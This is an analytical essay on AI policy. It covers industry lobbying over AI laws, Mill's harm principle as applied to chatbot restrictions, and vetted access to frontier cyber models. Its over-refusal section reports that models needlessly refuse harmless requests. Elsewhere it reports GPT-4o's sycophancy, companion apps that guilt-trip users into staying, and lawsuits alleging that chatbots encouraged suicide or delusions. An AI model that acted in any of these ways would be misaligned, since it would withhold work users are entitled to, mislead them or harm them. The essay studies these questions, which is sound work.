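Mistral did much to shape the debate over this law. In late 2023, when it was only months old, it lobbied against binding rules for the models underlying AI products. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, warned that the Act could hurt European start-ups. France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead. The final Act kept binding rules but included the open-source exemption. When Mistral kept its Mistral Large model closed and announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, some European lawmakers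 felt misled.

Mistral's change of plan doesn't prove its warnings were insincere, but it complicates Andreessen's account. A start-up and its national government can press for favorable rules as well as any large laboratory can, and Andreessen's firm had led an investment in Mistral that December.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe open releases as one of several ways companies influence future law. A company presents its openness as a service to research, then uses it to seek an exemption, helped by the loose definition of "open." Yew and Judge argue that lawmakers who look only at the benefits to research may miss what else the exemption does for the company, though they don't claim that those benefits are false.

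### When open developers were right

A California child-safety law shows that rules can badly burden small developers even if no large company intended it. The Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 requires operating system providers to ask users for their age or birth date when they set up an account, and to pass an age range to applications. Apple and Microsoft can do this fairly easily. But volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, some of which have no central user accounts. The law also seemed to make programmers responsible if they had only contributed a component to someone else's system.

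Open-source organizations and developers protested that small projects might have to stop serving Californians. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, reports that lawmakers responded with a revision in 2026. The revision covers finished consumer products but not their components. It also excludes anyone who distributes an operating system under a license that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach.

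The objection was sound because these developers had no practical way to carry out the duty it challenged. Slater concludes that obligations should depend on what a developer knows and controls, but he does not want a general exemption for open projects. By that standard, California was right to limit SB 1047's shutdown rule to copies under the developer's control. The same standard would still allow a duty to test open models before release.

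Slater adds that these corrections required people with both legal and technical expertise. Large companies employ such people, while a group of volunteers may not learn about a bill until it has passed. A law can therefore be bad for small developers simply because they were absent when lawmakers wrote it.

### What the companies lobbied for

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which they should have welcomed if large laboratories wanted strict rules to shut out rivals. Anthropic asked for major changes and, after getting some of them, said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Even Anthropic had argued for restraint, and Yew and Judge quote its 2024 comment that the "nascency" of AI testing was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." OpenAI had made a similar point to the federal government in 2023.

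SB 53 followed the same pattern. A 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an earlier draft that would have required audits, but only from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while industry associations opposed it.

Much of the industry has also tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. Several large technology companies and investors favored the idea, and Anthropic's chief executive opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Dellinger writes that Sacks supported the effort against state laws and had reportedly led the way in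 killing federal legislation that the industry wanted.

Campaign money has mostly gone in the same direction. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the founding donors of Leading the Future, a political committee that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It favors a single, light national standard, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own political committees. Anthropic, however, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. These early sums don't show what each side eventually spent, but they make it hard to argue that large AI companies as a group were paying for stricter rules.

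In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how industry influences American rules. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation or an emphasis on the wrong goals, which is nearly the reverse of what Andreessen described. Fifteen of them described companies setting the agenda, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Interviews can't measure how often capture happens, and the researchers chose experts who already thought about the problem.

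Anthropic fits his description best. It has backed state laws, and in June 2026 it proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. Its rivals have reason to be suspicious. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses it of trying to ban everything that makes open models good. But revenue-based penalties would fall heavily on Anthropic, and the tests would mainly affect the few companies at the frontier. The rivals with the most to lose are publishers of very strong open models, such as Moonshot.

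Some people with no obvious commercial reason to want rules also push for them. In late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI, according to Axios. Anthropic joined them. A slowdown could preserve the leading companies' advantage, but it could also delay the products that these employees' shares depend on.

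Capture could still happen later, through the way a new agency is funded and staffed. Clark reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a regulator modeled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers pay for FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. A similar body for AI would have expertise that the government often lacks. But if a few laboratories supplied most of its money and staff, they could write tests that suited their own methods and put rivals at a disadvantage without banning them. Giving open developers and academics seats on the regulator's board would make this harder, and the amended SB 1047 reserved seats for both on the board it proposed.

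### The bills before Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals to regulate frontier AI that were pending in Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the licensing that Andreessen feared, because it would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Its effect on competition will depend largely on how it defines an advanced model and how quickly officials must respond.

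The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Liability can be harder on a small company than any reporting duty, because one large judgment could bankrupt it. Exempting small companies would leave their victims without compensation. An insurance requirement might be fairer, though insurers would have to learn how to price the risk.

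None of the three would override stronger state laws. Companies that want a single national rule complain that requirements vary by state, and a laboratory covered by both SB 53 and the RAISE Act does face two deadlines for reporting an incident. But these frontier laws place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up has better grounds to complain about other state AI laws, such as those on hiring software or chatbots, which can apply to companies of any size.

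## The argument that adults should decide for themselves

AI companies restrict some requests that could hurt only the person who makes them. A chatbot may refuse to write an erotic story for an adult, water down a medical answer or discourage a user from treating it as a partner. Opponents call this paternalism and argue that competent adults should be free to take risks with their own lives. This argument often appears alongside the argument for democratized access. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives "democratized access to AI" as a core reason for having a Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave.

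### Mill's harm principle

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of anti-paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others, and that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for doing so. Mill accepted that others may still warn, argue or plead. He thought adults usually know their own circumstances better than an official does, and that people develop judgment by making choices, including bad ones.

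He did not apply the principle to children, and he allowed an exception for adults who don't know what they are doing. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the bystander should warn him and let him cross, unless he is delirious or too agitated to think. Philosophers now call this kind of interference soft paternalism.

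Mill also discussed poisons, which people buy both for innocent purposes and for murder. He accepted warning labels and favored requiring sellers to record each buyer's name and purpose. But he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poison expensive and sometimes impossible for honest buyers to get. So Mill, the classic opponent of paternalism, accepted a mild form of vetted access where a product could hurt other people.

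The principle limits coercion, and a company doesn't coerce anyone by declining to write erotica, any more than a bookshop does by declining to sell it. A law against companion chatbots for adults would be a much clearer violation. Still, Mill worried about social pressure as well as law, and a refusal matters more when a few companies supply most of the good models.

### Which restrictions protect the user

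| What an adult asks for | Who could be hurt | What Mill's principle allows |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Strangers | Refusal, whoever asks |
| A sexual image of a real person who has not agreed | The person shown | Refusal |
| An erotic story about invented adults | At most the user | No restriction |
| Frank facts about the risks of mixing drugs | Mainly the user | A warning along with the answer |
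| A chatbot that plays a romantic partner | Mainly the user | Honest labeling, but no ban |
| Help with a suicide plan | The user, who may be in no state to choose | Refusal and an attempt to get help |

The boundary between harming oneself and harming others is not perfectly sharp, since someone who ruins his own life usually hurts his family too. Mill answered that society may step in when a person breaks a definite duty to others, such as supporting his children. If grief and worry were enough to justify stepping in, the principle would permit almost any restriction.

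Both sides blur the distinction between harm to the user and harm to others. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said no idea was off limits as long as the model wasn't causing significant harm "to the user or others." That phrase treats the two kinds of harm as equally good reasons to refuse, so a rule against bomb instructions and a rule against blunt diet advice can both be presented as safety measures.

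Opponents of restrictions have made the reverse mistake. In January 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok were producing sexualized images of real women without their consent, and governments demanded that the company stop them. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said the critics wanted any excuse for censorship. But an adult's freedom to look at sexual material doesn't include the right to make it from photographs of people who haven't consented.

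### Counting needless refusals

Complaints about preachy chatbots predate the dispute over erotica. In early 2024 an art studio released Goody-2, a parody chatbot that refused every request on ethical grounds. A month later Anthropic said that its earlier Claude models had often refused unnecessarily.

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless prompts that look dangerous and counting how many it refuses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process," a question about stopping a computer program. XSTest, a 2023 benchmark by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe prompts of this kind, along with unsafe ones for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent of the safe prompts outright. On OR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark with 80,000 prompts, models that rejected more toxic prompts usually rejected more harmless ones too.

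Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and measured two rates:

- over-refusal rate = the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses
- harmful compliance rate = the share of toxic prompts that it answers with unsafe content

Some of their results on OR-Bench, rounded and listed from the fewest needless refusals to the most, were:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
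|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across the 21 models, the two rates were almost unrelated (r = −0.032). With so few models, a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible, but Qwen rarely made either mistake and Airavata often made both. A developer therefore can't excuse needless refusals by saying that safety requires them, and a critic can't assume that a model is better designed because it refuses less.

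Some of the refusals were insulting. One Llama model refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish, because it treated mentioning a religion as a sign of discrimination. Al Hasan and Biswas used two other AI models as judges, whose judgments mostly matched on refusals but often differed on what counted as harmful.

The models in the audit were mostly small and old, and newer ones seem to do much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, though it handled harmful ones somewhat worse than its recent predecessors. Separate filters still block some legitimate work in biology and cybersecurity. For the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic found very low over-refusal but some worse responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely corrected these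 by changing the standing instructions in its own app. These are the company's own tests, and tests of single questions can miss problems. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes a model that followed a user's instructions through part of a language lesson and then refused a safe request.

Over-refusal is also a different problem from paternalism. Refusing to explain how to stop a Python process is an error caused by misinterpreting the question, and no one defends it, whereas refusing to write erotica for an adult may be the result of a policy. Over-refusal benchmarks mostly count errors of interpretation, so a company could reduce its score to zero and still be as paternalistic as before.

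### Altman's promise of October 2025

On October 14, 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon let people choose a more human-like personality and, from December, would write erotica for verified adults, under a principle he called "treat adult users like adults." He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive because of concerns about mental health. MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT* quotes his admission that the restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many people without mental health problems.

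The erotica drew most of the criticism. Altman replied the next day that he had meant it as "just one example of us allowing more user freedom for adults" (The Daily Beast, *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post*, 2025). He also said that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, 2025). But he kept exceptions for minors and people in a mental health crisis (Storyboard18, *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*), and the company would still forbid uses that harmed others. His position, including the exceptions, is close to Mill's.

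Altman's argument also depended on the factual claim that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues." Two weeks later, the company published some evidence. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that reduced inadequate responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 percent. That is a large improvement by the company's own standard, but 20 to 35 percent of the inadequate responses remained.

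The adult mode did not arrive in December. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that OpenAI had repeatedly postponed it and no longer had a launch date. The company had made the launch conditional on reliable ways to keep minors out, so the practical obstacle for adults who wanted the mode was the difficulty of identifying minors. On OpenAI's community forum, one user accused the company of "sterilizing art" and demanded the age-verified mode.

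### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Adults have also demanded the right to keep a particular chatbot. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, while others described it as a friend or partner and wrote that they were grieving its loss. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. In January 2026, the company said it would retire the model from ChatGPT for good on February 13 because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Since ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, that could be hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, and some asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights.

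The protesters claimed that adults can judge for themselves which relationships do them good. Whether Mill's principle supports them depends partly on why OpenAI withdrew the model. A company is being paternalistic if it withdraws a product because it thinks its customers are too attached, but not if it retires an unpopular product to save money, even if its customers are miserable. OpenAI had both kinds of reason. It had already reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a tendency called sycophancy.

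The protests are strong evidence that some people valued GPT-4o a great deal, but they can't show whether it was good for them, because people fight to keep harmful habits as well as close friendships.

### Human agency in the Model Spec

In August 2025, while users were protesting the first withdrawal, Altman wrote that treating adults like adults would sometimes include pushing back on them to ensure they got what they "really want." A paternalist could say the same, but OpenAI was more careful in its later rules about who decides what a person really wants.

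OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves." Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism or worse. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user might regret it, but it should not treat a predicted change of mind as a decision the user has already made.

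Mowshowitz sums up the policy as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them. Mill would have had the bystander do the same at the risky bridge. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where OpenAI thinks people need protection. The model also shouldn't flatter people by giving the opinion it guesses they want to hear, though it can argue for one side if they ask. Avoiding flattery fits with respect for adults, because someone who gets only agreement has less information to choose with.

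Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give no guidance on difficult cases. The email case is easy because the sender will probably calm down by morning. A harder case is a lonely user who talks to the model for six hours a day, says he is happy and asks it to stop suggesting that he call a friend. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

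### Evidence of harm to users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. With 800 million users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two.

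Both sides can use these figures. Even if the groups don't overlap, they make up only 0.37 percent of users, which is a good reason not to restrict everyone else. But OpenAI also has good reason to take great care with these users, who could number almost three million a week. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. About 5 percent of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service this large will have many suicidal users. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the estimates could change considerably.

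Experiments give better evidence about causes, and their results are mixed. De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos did. They measured these effects over minutes and days. In a longer trial in 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. At the end, those who had used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

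That finding is weaker evidence of harm than it seems. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but let people decide how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. Everyone in the trial also used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have fared without one.

Restrictions on emotional conversations could also do harm. Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth tested Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by about half on average among those who used it, considerably more than among people on a waiting list. Clinicians had helped to develop Therabot, and staff monitored its conversations, so the result doesn't transfer to an ordinary chatbot. But it is a reason not to shut down every conversation about despair.

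### The lawsuits over suicides

Several families have sued AI companies after a relative's death. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the chatbots. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others.

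The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that GPT-4o discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods of suicide. OpenAI denies causing his death. It says that he was suicidal before he used ChatGPT, that he got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits against the company. Four concerned suicides, three of them by adults.

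The deaths are real, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It is much harder to establish whether a chatbot caused any particular death. The complaints contain selected excerpts from chats, and the defendants have an interest in stressing other causes. Neither a settlement nor a ruling that a case may proceed determines who was right.

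A December 2025 lawsuit complicates the distinction between harm to oneself and harm to others. The estate of a Connecticut woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her son's paranoid delusions about her before he killed her and himself. If this is true, a model's tendency to agree with its user, which seems to affect only that user, contributed to the death of someone who had never chosen to use it.

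### Minors, crises and products that hold attention

Almost nobody who argues for adult freedom extends the argument to children, so a company has to tell adults from minors. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that OpenAI introduced a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026 and said it would try to enroll young users automatically. Such a system will miss some minors and restrict some adults by mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 90 million adult users and 10 million minors, and that its software recognizes 90 percent of the minors but mistakes 5 percent of the adults for minors. It will miss 1 million minors and wrongly restrict 4.5 million adults, who will make up a third of everyone it restricts. Those adults may then have to show identification to get the restrictions lifted.

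An adult mode depends on recognizing teenagers and also on giving them a safe alternative, so it is harder to defend while that alternative is unreliable. In October 2026 the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the teen version of ChatGPT and rated it an unacceptable risk, with failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that guardrails OpenAI had promised were not working properly.

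Adults in crisis are closer to the man on the bridge. Many suicidal crises pass, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide, so stopping a person in crisis probably serves what he will want once it passes. This justifies refusing to help with a suicide plan and trying to connect him with other people. It doesn't justify refusing to discuss suicide at all, which could cut off someone who has finally begun to talk about it.

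Products designed to hold attention also raise doubt about whether the user's choice is free. De Freitas and colleagues examined how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the responses used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something, and in experiments these tactics led users to send up to 14 times as many further messages. An adult who keeps talking because he enjoys it is exercising his freedom, but that is much less clear when the app has pressured him to stay.

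Mill saw a version of this problem in the liquor trade. He defended the right to drink, but thought sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness was a real evil that justified state restrictions on them. Altman seems to have anticipated this worry. PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025) quotes him promising that ChatGPT would act like a friend only if the user wanted it to, "not because we are usage-maxxing." Users can't easily check such a promise, but a regulator could if it had access to the company's data on how it trains and tests its models.

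Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teen version proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features and leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. For example, the teen version is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan's conclusion is too broad, since a restriction that suits a 13-year-old may insult a 40-year-old. But he has a good point about professed feelings. A chatbot that sincerely tells an adult it loves him may be deceiving him about the very thing he is choosing, and Mill's principle does not protect fraud. This concern does not apply to the same words in a role-play the user asked for.

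### How far the anti-paternalist reply reaches

Anti-paternalists can accept most of these exceptions and still object to how companies apply them. Nearly any adult might be lonely, impulsive or subject to manipulation, so a company that treats these conditions as proof of incompetence can restrict everyone. Companies also want to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, and may say a restriction protects users when it mainly protects the company. And users who want an unrestricted companion can run an open model at home, where no one will notice if they get into trouble.

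That reply is persuasive about erotic fiction for verified adults, frank information about personal risks, and companionship that the user knows is artificial. The evidence of harm from these uses is too weak to override an adult's considered choice, and companies have milder tools, such as warnings, breaks and settings that the user controls. California took roughly this approach in a law signed the day before Altman's announcement. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also regularly remind users they know are minors to take a break.

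The reply does not justify helping someone make a weapon or a sexual image of a neighbor. It is also a weak defense of manipulative design, because a rule against guilt-tripping users who try to leave restricts the company and makes users freer. OpenAI could extend the same idea by letting adults turn on any of the teen version's protections. A person who knows he talks to ChatGPT too late at night could then set it in advance to stop.

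## The argument against letting credentials decide who gets access

Critics of credentials in AI may accept that a company needs to know who its customer is, but they object when the company uses a job title, a license or a well-known employer to decide what the customer may do. They often make the same distinction Mill made for buyers of poison, between recording a name and demanding a doctor's certificate.

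Critics object to three practices: AI companies vet users before opening their strongest models, states allow only licensed professionals to give some kinds of advice, and governments rely on AI safety experts to judge which models are dangerous. Vetting assesses whether someone will misuse a model, licensing assesses competence, and an expert's standing gives others a reason to believe a claim. A credential can be useful for one of these purposes and nearly worthless for another. A medical license, for example, is decent evidence of competence but weak evidence of good intentions.

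### How Anthropic and OpenAI choose

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners that received Mythos Preview when the program began on April 7, among them Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, and Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million in free usage.

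In June it added about 150 organizations, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic said a successful attack on the code of any of these organizations could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements.

This standard favors large institutions almost by definition, even though it has nothing to do with degrees or wealth. Anthropic also applied it on its own authority. Organizations spent the two months after the launch lobbying the company for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

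*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the public got Fable 5 on June 9, while Mythos 5 went to vetted partners who already had access. When Fable's filters detected a risky question about cybersecurity or biology, they passed it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic has kept this split in later versions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent on a set of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. The public therefore gets almost the same model for most purposes, and the restriction mainly affects people who work in the restricted fields.

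OpenAI set up three levels of access to GPT-5.5 in May 2026, and Anthropic divided its vetting program into three tiers in October.

| Level of access | Work it is meant for | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | General use | Anyone |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Most defensive security work | Verified defenders |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorized break-in tests | A smaller group, after stronger checks |
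| Anthropic: Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organizations only |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorized tests of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organizations that Anthropic reviews with the US government |

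OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differ. When a user asks for a working demonstration of a published software flaw, the ordinary model refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. The Trusted Access version writes the demonstration but won't run it against a live website, which GPT-5.5-Cyber will do. Approved users mainly got fewer refusals, since OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

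OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak. It checks individual applicants' subscriptions, identities and use of hardware security keys. These checks are close to Mill's register of poison buyers. Anthropic's upper tiers are closer to his example of a doctor's certificate, because individuals can't apply for them.

### The "permanent underclass"

Many developers saw these arrangements as the start of a class system. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a ‘Permanent Underclass’* quotes an X user who wrote that the permanent underclass "has a start date now: June 23." That was the day Anthropic planned to start charging for Fable 5 by usage instead of including it in subscriptions. The post was therefore a complaint about price, which would have applied even if Anthropic had vetted nobody.

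The blogger Vonng distinguishes "a status barrier and a price barrier" and objects to the first, because someone who is not on the list can't buy access at any price. He doubts that the restriction is really temporary, because the twelve companies behind the launch will have secured their systems and built further advantages by the time others get the model. "What you get is always the hand-me-down," he writes. He expects every AI lab to restrict access in the same way.

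The newsletter Code of Us calls the program a preview of "techno feudalism," in which a few companies own the models and ration access by invitation. In *An Americanized Caste System*, eablair1 blames the government as well, arguing that officials and technology companies, for different reasons, want the public to get a worse product than their friends do.

The argument common to these posts runs roughly as follows:

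1. People with the best models gain an advantage over people without them.
2. AI companies give the best models first to organizations that are already powerful.
3. Those organizations use the head start to pull further ahead.
4. The same thing happens with each new model, so the gap becomes permanent.

Step 3 is only partly true of security work. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a video tool built into many programs. The maintainers fixed both, which protected everyone who installed the updates.

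It is more plausible for companies that sell security. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners, and a smaller competitor without Mythos might struggle to match what they found. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the October rules for vetted users, limits this advantage. Approved organizations may use the models on their own systems but need separate approval to use them to serve customers, and Anthropic was not yet considering applications for products that customers operate themselves. Requiring separate approval also gives Anthropic a say over who can compete in the security business.

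Step 4 has not come true so far. The public got the filtered version after two months. After six months, independent researchers could apply for a newer Mythos model through the Defense tier. The price of a Mythos model has also fallen, from $25 to $8 per million input tokens. But each new model could still bring another gap of several months, which is long enough to matter to a small security firm.

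The best reply to the complaint is Willison's (2026) *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He noted that he was not a trusted partner and wrote, "I can live with that." He thought the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, he wrote that unequal access was harming security. These positions are compatible, since extra time helps defenders less once attackers have other capable models.

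Gizmodo also suggests that a shortage of computing power shaped Anthropic's rollout at least as much as safety did. If so, Anthropic would have had to ration Mythos even without the vetting, probably by price, and the underclass described in the X post would have been just as large.

Leicht, who writes on AI policy, worries more about what governments will do with the precedent. Once a company has given defenders a model first, officials may notice that restricted access also serves the national interest and consider making it a general rule. The US government's role in Anthropic's top tier makes this worry more concrete.

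### Whom the checks wrongly exclude

AppSec Santa (2026), a one-person research practice, asked Claude to explain how a computer worm stole login tokens from AI coding tools, including Claude's own. The filters blocked the request. The researcher applied for verification at noon and got approval at 3:27 p.m. Claude then answered essentially the same question when the researcher sent it again.

That is fast, but the applicant could point to published research and an existing practice. A student, or a researcher who works under a pseudonym, has less to show. A good record also doesn't prove good intentions. Jia Tan did more than two years of useful work on xz before planting a backdoor in it. Companies regularly pay freelancers to try to break into their systems, but under the October rules, someone who applies as an individual can't get the tier designed for that work.

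Biologists had a different problem in June, because Fable's filters reacted to questions that Gizmodo compares to a third-grader's homework. Anthropic had warned that the filters were conservative. Wondrasek (2026), in *Anthropic’s Two-Tier AI Strategy and the Governance Questions That Follow*, reports the company's figure that filters affected less than 5 percent of sessions. An average can hide a heavy burden on a few fields. If biologists and security staff made up a tenth of all sessions, the filters could have interrupted almost half of theirs without pushing the average above 5 percent. Life scientists can now apply to their own verification program.

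Small open-source maintainers may suffer more from other people's access than from their own lack of it. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, on the flood of AI-assisted security reports he receives. Many are very good, and he was spending hours a day on them. A maintainer in his position needs help fixing flaws at least as much as he needs another tool for finding them.

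In October, Anthropic (2026) announced free regular scans for open-source projects and admitted that Project Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk." The scans give maintainers some of the benefit of a strong model without giving them access to it. They could also add to workloads like Stenberg's, though Anthropic says it will propose patches too. Anthropic's earlier *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced grants for patching widely used projects, beginning with a small number of larger ones.

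Foreign bodies can be denied access because they are foreign, whatever their professional record. According to Wondrasek, the European Union's cybersecurity agency was not in Project Glasswing at first and got access around June 1 after weeks of negotiation. Less than two weeks later, the June order barred foreigners from the newer Mythos 5. Under its October rules, Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to share its access. It is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

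In *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, written for a Japanese research institute, Tanabe (2026) foresees that companies may provide AI in two tiers. For countries outside the United States, the tiers would depend partly on American foreign policy, so an agency there could meet every requirement of a vetting program and still lose access.

All this evidence comes from individual cases. To judge a vetting program, we need to know how many honest applicants it turns away and how many dishonest ones it lets in. The second number is hard to find, but AI companies could publish the number of applications and refusals for each tier, along with waiting times, without identifying anyone.

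### Chatbots without a license

The economist Milton Friedman made the same complaint about professional licensing in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), where he argued that licensing doctors restricts their number and raises their fees. Critics of new chatbot laws argue that the poor will lose the only adviser they can afford, while the rich will still see a lawyer or therapist. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got too little help or none with 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems.

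Illinois passed one of these laws in August 2025. It forbids using AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions but lets licensed professionals use it for administrative and supplementary work. OPEN MINDS's *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy* reports that Mario Treto, who heads the state's licensing department, said people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals", not computer programs.

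Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) quotes a description of the law as also aimed at "protecting the jobs" of the state's thousands of behavioral health providers. This gives critics clear evidence that the law is meant to serve therapists' interests, but it doesn't show that AI therapy is safe, because a rule can protect both patients and therapists' incomes.

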